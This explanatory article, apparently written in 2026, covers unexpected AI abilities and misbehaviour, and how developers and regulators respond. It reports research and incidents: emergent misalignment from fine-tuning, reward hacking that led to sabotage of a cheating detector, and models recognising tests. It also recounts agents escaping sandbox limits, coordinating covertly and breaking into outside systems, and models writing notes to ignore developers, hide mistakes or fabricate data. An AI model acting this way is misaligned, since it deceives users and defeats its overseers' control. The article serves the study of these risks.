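The apparent size of the jump depends on the test, much as it did for GPT-3's arithmetic. The gain is moderate on CyberGym, or smaller if one uses the later figure of 74% for Opus 4.6 that Epoch AI adopted. It is tenfold on ExploitGym, which is much harder and gives credit only for a complete attack.

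#### Did Anthropic train the model for this?

Anthropic says it did not set out to make the model good at cybersecurity. On the launch page for Project Glasswing, it calls this strength "a direct result of that broader capability" in coding and working independently. Chief executive Dario Amodei said in the launch video that "as a side effect of being good at code, it's also good at cyber", according to LLMBase's *Anthropic Claude Mythos Preview powers Project Glasswing cybersecurity consortium*. The article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* makes a slightly stronger claim, that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks. SecurityWeek also relies on Anthropic's launch post for its explanation. None of these sources independently confirms Anthropic's account, because only Anthropic knows what was in the training.

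The claim is plausible, because a program that can understand and rewrite complicated software has most of what it needs to find mistakes in it. But even if the model wasn't trained specifically to find security flaws, Anthropic trains on public web text, which includes a great deal of writing about them. So it's likely that nobody set the skill as a goal and that the training text supported it well.

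An ability that developers did not intend can still be foreseeable. The AI Security Institute has tested models on cybersecurity since 2023, and scores had risen quickly before Mythos Preview. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of the security tasks models could do was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin. The institute could not say whether the two models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend, because only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

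*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index, using the same method as Epoch AI's general index. It found that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Someone who extended that trend would have expected a model this strong around the end of 2026 instead of in April. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

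#### What caused the jump

Anthropic had some warning, because early signs during training suggested that Mythos Preview would be very capable in general. For the first time, the company held a 24-hour safety review before letting its staff use an early version widely. Anthropic also tracks its models on its own version of Epoch AI's index, where the trend bent upwards with Mythos Preview. The recent rate of progress was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on where one places the bend. The model's position on the index is also uncertain, because few benchmarks are hard enough to place it accurately.

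According to an Anthropic statement quoted in a comment on the LessWrong post *Over eight months of progress in two*, Mythos Preview was 5.8 points, or about five months of progress, above the company's earlier trend of 13.6 points a year. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was only 1.0 point above the same trend.

Anthropic attributes the bend to particular advances by its human researchers, based on interviews with them. It has not published what the advances were, and concedes that this is the part of its argument it can least support in public. If the account is right, the cause was a better training method, though the company might also have made the model larger. Outsiders can't check, because Anthropic hasn't published the number of parameters. The newer version of Mythos Preview that the institute tested completed twice as many attacks as the older one. Both were versions of the same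 model, presumably with the same number of parameters, so the improvement probably came from training rather than size.

Poor tests also contributed to the surprise. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that when Anthropic announced the model, no public benchmark for writing attacks was hard enough to measure it. ExploitBench and ExploitGym appeared within weeks. If they had existed in February, Opus 4.6's score of 15 out of 898 (under 2%) would have shown that the ability was starting to develop, but not how fast it was about to grow.

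#### Was it overhyped?

The security expert Bruce Schneier called the announcement "very much a PR play" in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*. Other sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several benchmarks and had been released without causing a disaster.

Epoch AI tested this reading by separating the skill of finding a flaw from that of building an attack that uses it, which announcements tend to mix. The advance in building attacks was large. Some of the comparisons with GPT-5.5 had used an early version of Mythos Preview, and others tests on which both models were near the maximum score.

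The evidence of a leap in finding flaws is much weaker. In April, the number of serious flaws on public record at 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 average, and in May it was 262% above. Anthropic had just given its partners up to $100 million worth of access, though, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same effort. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a small and heavily checked program for transferring data, whose maintainers had already searched the code with other AI tools. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the newer one mainly wastes less of people's time.

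The simulated network was also easier to attack than a real one, because it had no defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute therefore claims only that the model can attack small, poorly defended systems once somebody has given it network access.

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for such dangers, told Axios that other companies would have similar models within 6 to 18 months. About a month later, GPT-5.5 completed the institute's 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, matching the first version of Mythos Preview. It was still well behind Mythos Preview on ExploitGym and ExploitBench. So the forecast was too slow for the 32-step attack but may have been about right for the other two tests.

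In the first weeks of Mythos Preview's internal use at Anthropic, staff made several claims that the model had produced a major research result by itself. Anthropic followed them up and found that each contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, in some cases because the model had carried out an idea that a person had already worked out. Outside testers got a firmer result on an unpublished machine-learning problem, where Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key ideas and Opus 4.6 had found two.

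### Emergent misalignment

Developers have been surprised by how models tend to behave, as well as by what they can do. Training can change a model's behaviour without adding any ability. Researchers call a model misaligned if it acts against what its developers or users want.

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes the most discussed example. The researchers further trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each paired with a reply whose code contained a security flaw that the assistant didn't mention. The examples included no opinions, violence or talk about AI. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It sometimes answered that AI should enslave humans, praised dictators, or gave dangerous advice.

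This happened in about 20% of answers to eight selected questions and about 6% of answers to a broader set that the researchers had fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o and a copy trained on safe code gave almost no such answers.

As a control, the researchers trained another copy on the same flawed code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code to use in a computer security class. That copy behaved normally, so flawed code alone was not enough to cause the bad behaviour. The likely reason is that a model can predict the original examples well by imitating someone who secretly harms people, and such a person would also behave badly in other ways.

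Model size doesn't explain the effect, though rates of misalignment varied widely between models. Trained on the same data, the smaller GPT-4o mini showed almost no misalignment, while Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, gave misaligned answers about 5% of the time. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) replaced the code with bad medical, financial and sporting advice. They got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and found the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. As with many abilities on the 2022 list, the size at which the effect appeared depended on the training text.

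Researchers at OpenAI (Wang and colleagues, 2025, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*) also reproduced the effect with reinforcement learning. In the affected models, they found a pattern of activity that also occurs when a model processes the words of morally questionable characters. Answers got worse when the researchers strengthened this pattern and better when they weakened it. Training the models on a few hundred examples of good behaviour undid most of the damage.

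All of these teams set out to produce bad behaviour or used bad examples, so their results may not apply to ordinary training. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) came closer to ordinary training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model texts that described ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real tasks of the kind Anthropic uses. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training its behaviour became worse in other ways. When they asked it to work on a tool for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool in 12% of cases. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but its other behaviour did not become worse.

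Betley and colleagues found the original result by accident while studying something else, and the researchers they surveyed before publishing had not expected it. Weak testing can't explain the surprise, because the behaviour was not already present in earlier models and nobody had overlooked a score. People had no theory that predicted how training a model on code would affect its answers about politics. The sceptics are right that the rates depend strongly on the questions. The 20% comes from questions selected partly because they produced striking answers, so it is a poor guide to how such a model would behave with typical users.

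### Models that notice they are being tested

A model that recognises it is being tested can behave better than it otherwise would. Researchers look for this recognition, called evaluation awareness, mainly in the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The model may write there that the situation looks artificial or that somebody is probably checking its honesty.

During one OpenAI training run in 2025, the share of answers in which the model remarked that it might be in a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, though nobody had set out to teach it this. OpenAI was studying the problem with Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, describes an attempt to train OpenAI's o3 not to act secretly against its instructions. Its rate of secret actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, but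 it also became more likely to mention that it might be in a test. When the researchers edited its reasoning to remove these remarks, secret actions became more frequent again, so some of the apparent improvement came from the model recognising the test.

The rise from 2% to 20.6% happened within one training run, between earlier and later versions of the same network. The number of parameters did not change, which rules out size as the cause more firmly than in any other case here.

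A better explanation is that training rewarded the behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a model will often earn more reward if it pays attention to what the grader rewards. Weak testing probably contributed too, because many tests of honesty describe contrived situations, and a model that calls them artificial is correct. The finding is a concern under either explanation, because both imply that more training of the same kind would make the tests less reliable.

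The figures also count only what the model wrote down. A model could recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention tests more often only because its reasoning had become longer. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic therefore also looked inside the network for signs of awareness that did not appear in the text.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious incident of 2026 took place in July, while OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity skills. AI agents got around the limits on their internet access and broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Hürriyet Daily News, *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*). *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (Martin, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

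METR investigated the incident and published its findings in August 2026. The test involved about 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed it had isolated from one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel, and about 700 agents joined the attack. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored.

The sceptical reading explains much of this. OpenAI had asked the agents to break into computer systems, in an environment that was less isolated than the company thought. The agents went after information that would have helped them score well, which an agent trained to raise its score would have reason to do. Anthropic had similar problems. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Claude models broke into three real organisations because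 Anthropic had configured its tests wrongly.

But a configuration mistake explains only how the agents could get out. OpenAI had not told them to attack a real company, and a person taking the same test would probably have understood that Hugging Face was off limits. The cooperation between hundreds of agents is even harder to explain by such a mistake. OpenAI evidently had not expected it, since it had designed the test on the assumption that the agents worked separately.

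It is unclear whether size played a part. Testing that would mean giving older and smaller models the same test with the same gap. Even then, models that stayed inside might have been more obedient, or not skilled enough to find the way out. Tools clearly mattered, because none of this could have happened without a network connection.

In September, researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had also written some 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers, which had received only about 20 edits in the previous ten years. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had known about the episode and had not made it public, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

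### Six reports from OpenAI

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published reports on six more cases of what it called "unexpected or concerning" behaviour and promised to disclose such cases regularly. All six were discovered during training or testing, according to ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026). The Romanian news report *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, from Mediafax, gives the fullest account.

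Several of the cases involve notes that a model writes to itself. On a long task, the model summarises its work so far, and a fresh copy continues from the summary. Everything in the summary becomes part of that copy's instructions.

| What happened | Most plausible ordinary explanation |
|---|---|
| An unreleased model added orders to its own notes, including one to ignore the developer's messages | None obvious; OpenAI saw no clear reward for it |
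| GPT-5.6 Sol wrote notes telling itself to hide mistakes or invent missing data | Training may reward answers that look complete |
| A model used somebody else's access key without permission, failed to get the figures it wanted, and made them up | The same, with a task it could not finish honestly |
| Models put files on the public internet without asking the user | Their tools could not do what the task required |
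| Agents in separate training runs left one another messages in a shared storage system | The storage was open to all of them, and the messages improved their answers |
| Agents shared a spreadsheet through a public website | OpenAI had set up their shared folders wrongly |

The spreadsheet case fits the sceptical reading best. OpenAI asked the agents to work together but mistakenly prevented them from opening each other's files, so they found another way to finish the job. OpenAI has since repaired the folders and switched off live internet access during training. It still gives this kind of incident its highest urgency rating, because the workaround put a file where anyone could have read it.

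The two upload cases had a similar cause, but the models showed worse judgement. One agent had already found the correct answer with its own code. The task asked for a source on the web, so the agent uploaded its own file to have something to cite. The citation failed even though the upload succeeded. This is a familiar failure, in which a model satisfies the wording of a request but defeats its purpose.

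The hidden notes of GPT-5.6 Sol are more troubling. In one, an agent that couldn't find some historical figures proposed inventing plausible ones and telling the user only if asked. Hürriyet Daily News adds that later copies often followed such instructions. Rewards in training would explain the notes, but OpenAI chose those rewards and did not intend this result. The behaviour is similar to the cheating that Anthropic's researchers studied in 2025, so after their experiment a developer had some reason to expect it.

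The unreleased model is the only case the sceptical reading does not cover. It belonged to the Astra family, and OpenAI found 27 notes in which it had added instructions unrelated to its task. According to Martin, one note described the model as "freed from the roles and identities that bind other chatbots". Such text is common on the internet, where people use it to get chatbots to ignore their rules, so the model may have been repeating something from its training data. That would explain the wording, but not why the model wrote it during unrelated work.

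People who follow the field closely were less surprised than the companies' language suggests. OpenAI had earlier taken an internal model offline to build better safeguards, and it described the problems frankly. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, thezvi praised this openness but did not find the failures very surprising. Researchers had predicted for years, in general terms, that models would exploit badly chosen rewards. They could not predict which model would do so, how, or when, and developers need those details to build safeguards.

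### Why the cases give no overall frequency

OpenAI warns that its six reports describe individual cases and do not measure how often its models behave this way. The company picked the cases, and a case can qualify for a report without causing harm or being part of a pattern. Most of the cases also come from training, where developers give a model difficult tasks and reward success, so they don't represent ordinary use.

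For most of the cases, only the number of bad examples is public, so outsiders can't calculate how often the behaviour occurs. The 27 altered notes would be about 1 in 370 if OpenAI had searched 10,000 notes and about 1 in 370,000 if it had searched 10 million. OpenAI describes the behaviour as extremely rare, which fits the second figure better.

Mediafax reports that 2.15% of the notes that OpenAI monitored in the training of GPT-5.6 Sol contained instructions to hide mistakes or similar misbehaviour, compared with 0.27% in the training of GPT-6 Astra. Of the comparisons in the six reports, this is the closest to giving two models the same test, and the newer model's rate was about an eighth of the older one's. But these are shares of notes rather than tasks. If a long task produces 40 notes, and each is equally likely to contain such an instruction independently of the others, 58% of Sol's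 tasks would include at least one, and 10% of Astra's. If the bad notes instead came in clusters, the share of affected tasks could be far smaller. The rates also depend on how well the monitoring works, and a model that phrased its notes more discreetly would appear to have improved.

Monitoring also takes time. OpenAI discovered the altered notes on 9 August, 22 days after the date it gives for the incident, and discovered the misuse of the access key after ten days. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that Mythos Preview's most worrying actions appeared only after Anthropic's 24-hour review, when staff were already using the model and the company was monitoring it. A short test cannot easily reproduce long tasks on a real network.

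OpenAI makes a similar argument about released models on its alignment research blog. It expects some "unknown unknowns" to appear only when models are put to the full range of uses, and it has tried to find them by analysing conversations in which users seem dissatisfied. This method depends on users reacting to the problem, even if they don't realise what went wrong, so it would probably miss an invented figure that looked right.

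## Does unpredictability make larger models more dangerous, and what do safety rules assume?

Most of the abilities that have surprised researchers, such as adding three-digit numbers, are harmless, but a dangerous one could appear in the same way. CSET gives the example of a model that suddenly becomes able to find and exploit critical software flaws at a certain scale. For such a surprise to cause harm, researchers must fail to foresee the ability from weaker models, the developer must also miss it after training, and the model or its users must use it harmfully before anyone puts safeguards in place.

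### How well the argument holds up

Developers can foresee some dangerous abilities more easily than others. In cybersecurity, test results had been improving for several years before Claude Mythos Preview, although the model arrived about seven months ahead of the trend. Forecasters have much less evidence to extrapolate from for biological weapons. CSET describes a RAND Corporation experiment in which groups of researchers, some with a language model and some without, spent hundreds of hours devising and scoring plans for an attack. The models of the time didn't seem to help. To predict when a future model would help, forecasters would need a simpler measure that improves steadily and is connected to the result, which CSET thinks would not be straightforward to develop.

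Developers can also miss an ability in a finished model. It took almost a year after GPT-4's release to design and run trials like RAND's. Failing to find an ability in a test generally doesn't prove that the model lacks it. For example, an automated search might find a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards even if a human tester couldn't.

The last part of the argument is weaker, because a developer can limit who uses a new model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But restricting access does not help during training and testing, which is when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It also stops working once a developer publishes a model's parameters.

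None of this is specific to size, since more reinforcement learning or a network connection can surprise a developer as much as extra parameters can. A predictable model isn't necessarily safe, because a developer who forecast its hacking skills exactly would still have to prevent their misuse.

### When steady improvement produces a sudden danger

If the underlying skills improve smoothly, people have a better chance of seeing a danger coming, but it may still arrive quickly. Suppose that an attack takes 32 steps and that the model succeeds at each step with the same probability p. Suppose also that the steps are independent, and that the model can't retry a failed step, so one failure ends the attack. Then

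chance of completing the attack = p^32

| Reliability per step | 80% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of completing all 32 steps | 0.08% | 3% | 19% | 52% | 72% |
| Average number of steps completed | 4.0 | 8.7 | 15.3 | 23.3 | 27.2 |
| Chance of completing, with one retry per step | 27% | 72% | 92% | 99% | 99.7% |

The same arithmetic makes all-or-nothing scores jump. As reliability on each step rises from 90% to 98%, the model goes from almost always failing to succeeding about half the time. A tester who ran the 90% model ten times would have a 71% chance of seeing no complete attack and might conclude that the danger was remote.

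The average number of steps completed gives an earlier warning. Claude Opus 4.6 failed all ten attempts at the AI Security Institute's simulated attack, which also has 32 steps, but it completed 16 steps on average. Under these assumptions, that average would mean a roughly one-in-five chance of completing the attack on any attempt.

Real attacks break the assumptions in ways that can raise or lower the success rate. An agent can often see that a command has failed and try again. With one retry per step, the 90% model completes the attack 72% of the time instead of 3%, with no change to the model itself. A model might also succeed every time at 31 steps but always fail at the remaining one, so it would never finish despite an average reliability of 97%. If a later model learned that step, the success rate would jump from 0% to 100%, and nobody could have predicted when from the average reliability.

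Something like this may happen in ordinary programming. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) felt that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, had made a small improvement that "tips across an invisible capability line", making many harder coding problems solvable. This is one user's impression, but we would expect it from the table.

Smooth progress therefore reduces the danger only if someone has identified the steps and tested earlier models on them. This is feasible for attacks on computer networks, where experts know the steps, but much harder for a kind of harm that nobody has thought of.

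### A threshold on training compute

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It can argue that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk. The Commission can also apply the same duties to models below the threshold.

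A compute threshold is well suited to unforeseen abilities because a developer can calculate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test, and a regulator doesn't have to know which abilities to look for. But a regulator can't tell from the threshold what those abilities might be, and crossing it only triggers duties without stopping the training.

Compute and ability are also only loosely connected. Llama 3.1, from 2024, is well above the threshold, while the newer Ling-1T is below it. Mistral Large 4 would also be below it if Mistral trained it on 20 trillion tokens, unless reinforcement learning added another 4 × 10^24 operations. If Epoch AI is right that better post-training can replace about nine tenths of a model's pre-training, the compute needed for a given ability has already fallen far since the EU chose the threshold.

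The Act counts the computing power used in pre-training and in post-training before release. It doesn't count the computing power a model uses while it answers, so a user can bring out a new ability by giving the model better tools or letting it reason for longer, without affecting the total.

### Tests for listed dangers

Developers' own safety frameworks are based on abilities instead of compute. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI tests its models in these areas at set points, such as before a release, and a model that reaches the "High" or the more serious "Critical" level needs stronger safeguards.

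Such tests can detect a dangerous ability whether it came from size, training text or reinforcement learning. They are much less useful for detecting an ability that is not on the list. Emergent misalignment, for example, didn't fit any of the three areas. Testing before release can also miss an ability that users later bring out with a better prompt, and it happens too late to prevent accidents inside the company. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI therefore added monitoring of everything the model does, including its written reasoning, and a mandatory alignment test before wider internal use.

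In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, would reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it tightened its controls without waiting for proof. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company restricted network access and permissions across its research systems, put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and began rewriting its framework. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes OpenAI as saying it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", which included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models meant for release.

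Taking precautions when a developer "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability is sensible if tests can't prove that the ability is absent, though it causes some unnecessary delay when the suspicion is wrong. But this approach works only for dangers that someone already suspects, and in this case the warning came partly from an accident. eWeek reports that OpenAI tightened its controls after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during cybersecurity tests.

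### Slower scaling or better measurement?

Some people conclude from the surprises that developers should scale up more slowly or in smaller stages. The arithmetic of the 32-step attack supports smaller stages. If the first model fails 10% of the time at each step and every new model halves that rate, the chance of completing the attack rises from 3% to 19%, 44% and then 67%. A developer who skips the second model goes from 3% to 44% without testing a model that succeeds 19% of the time. Small stages help less if the improvement comes from reinforcement learning or new tools, unless the developer introduces those gradually too.

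In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on what developers and governments choose to do. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he wants the law to block companies from training or deploying models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety. He thinks a complete halt is neither feasible nor desirable. Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model from November to January, and he says it will wait longer if its safety progress is unsatisfactory.

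Amodei also proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports. The wait is meant to prevent rapid cycles of self-improvement, but it would also leave time for unexpected behaviour to appear. Anthropic has begun a voluntary 14-day wait, which may be too short, since OpenAI took 22 days to discover that one of its models had added orders to its own notes.

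Others think better measurement is enough, at least for regulation. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* describes an earlier OpenAI proposal for CAISI, a US government centre for AI standards, to run mandatory tests of the most capable models. CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. Some evidence suggests that forecasts can improve with practice. CSET mentions competitions run by Steinhardt in which researchers badly underestimated the 2022 scores but did much better a year later. Still, a trial like RAND's can take longer than developers now take to produce the next model, and its results are of limited use if nobody can delay a release because of them.

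Some people also think the fear is exaggerated. CSET reports that the US House Science Committee described the 2022 paper on emergent abilities as "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis", which goes well beyond what Schaeffer and colleagues claimed. President Trump objects for a reason unrelated to emergence. According to The Insider's *OpenAI приостановила обучение новых ИИ-моделей после серии инцидентов*, he regards fears about AI as overblown, plans no limits of his own, and told reporters that people want to stop American progress because the country is well ahead of China.

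A more serious argument for training much smarter models quickly is that defenders need strong models to protect against dangerous ones. In a September passage reproduced in Willison (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called this the strongest argument for doing so, but added that it must not become an excuse for recklessness.

### OpenAI's proposal of November 2026

Two months later, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) suggested combining measurement with limits. He wants developers to track the pre-training loss of their models, and he published OpenAI's figures even though they help competitors. The figures come from a fixed sample of the company's internal code, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities OpenAI saw at different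 levels. The table's middle column converts each loss into the typical probability of the correct next token.

| Loss | Typical probability | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful chain-of-thought reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Over 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.70 to 0.68 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities in the last range. He writes that he doesn't know what they will be and that "we may not be testing for them today" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He also expects current methods of checking models' behaviour to get worse as models get better at recognising tests. He therefore proposes that developers agree on a limit, defined by loss and other measurements, that they won't pass until they can monitor models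 better. One possible condition for passing it is a successor to the programs that now read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

Used this way, the loss marks a point where people should expect something new, as the EU's compute threshold does. It doesn't have to predict particular abilities. A researcher at METR, quoted by thezvi, considers loss a better marker than compute because much recent progress has come from using compute more efficiently. A model that reaches a lower loss with the same compute would cross a loss limit but not a compute limit.

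The biggest weakness of a limit on pre-training loss is that it doesn't account for what happens after pre-training, as Pachocki acknowledges, according to Mint's *Explained*. GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, so a limit slightly below that level could have allowed nearly three years of progress. The lowest achievable loss is also unknown. Pachocki expects that as loss approaches this minimum, smaller reductions will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence, so a limit would have to be very precise.

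Comparing the losses of different companies' models is also difficult. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. For example, if two equally good models have a total loss of 900 on the same text, but one splits it into 1,200 tokens and the other into 1,500, their losses per token are 0.75 and 0.60. Dividing by the number of characters would fix this, and OpenAI staff replied that such adjustments are not hard. Deliberate cheating is a harder problem. In a comment on the same post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a developer could easily make a model's loss worse while barely affecting the abilities it cares about. He would prefer caps on compute or delays before deployment. Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most other measures, but he would start by stopping all training until developers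 have agreed on rules.

The essay commits OpenAI to very little. Exame notes that it announces no agreement between companies and no rule in force, and that the range from 0.70 to 0.68 is an extrapolation, not the proposed ceiling. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki set no first limit and no date. OpenAI has only published its figures, and InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that outsiders can't verify them.

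On 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman followed with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could rise as safeguards improve, but developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold. OpenAI itself pledges that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control to do so, and it asks other developers to make the same pledge, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The statement leaves open who would enforce the limits, and Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

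OpenAI has made a firmer promise elsewhere, to slow or stop work on systems that it can't safeguard as its Preparedness Framework requires. However, the forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that the framework lets the company adjust its required safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable system without similar protection. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, remain more protective than the competitor, and judge for itself that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Common limits would make such a clause less necessary, but only if competitors accepted them.
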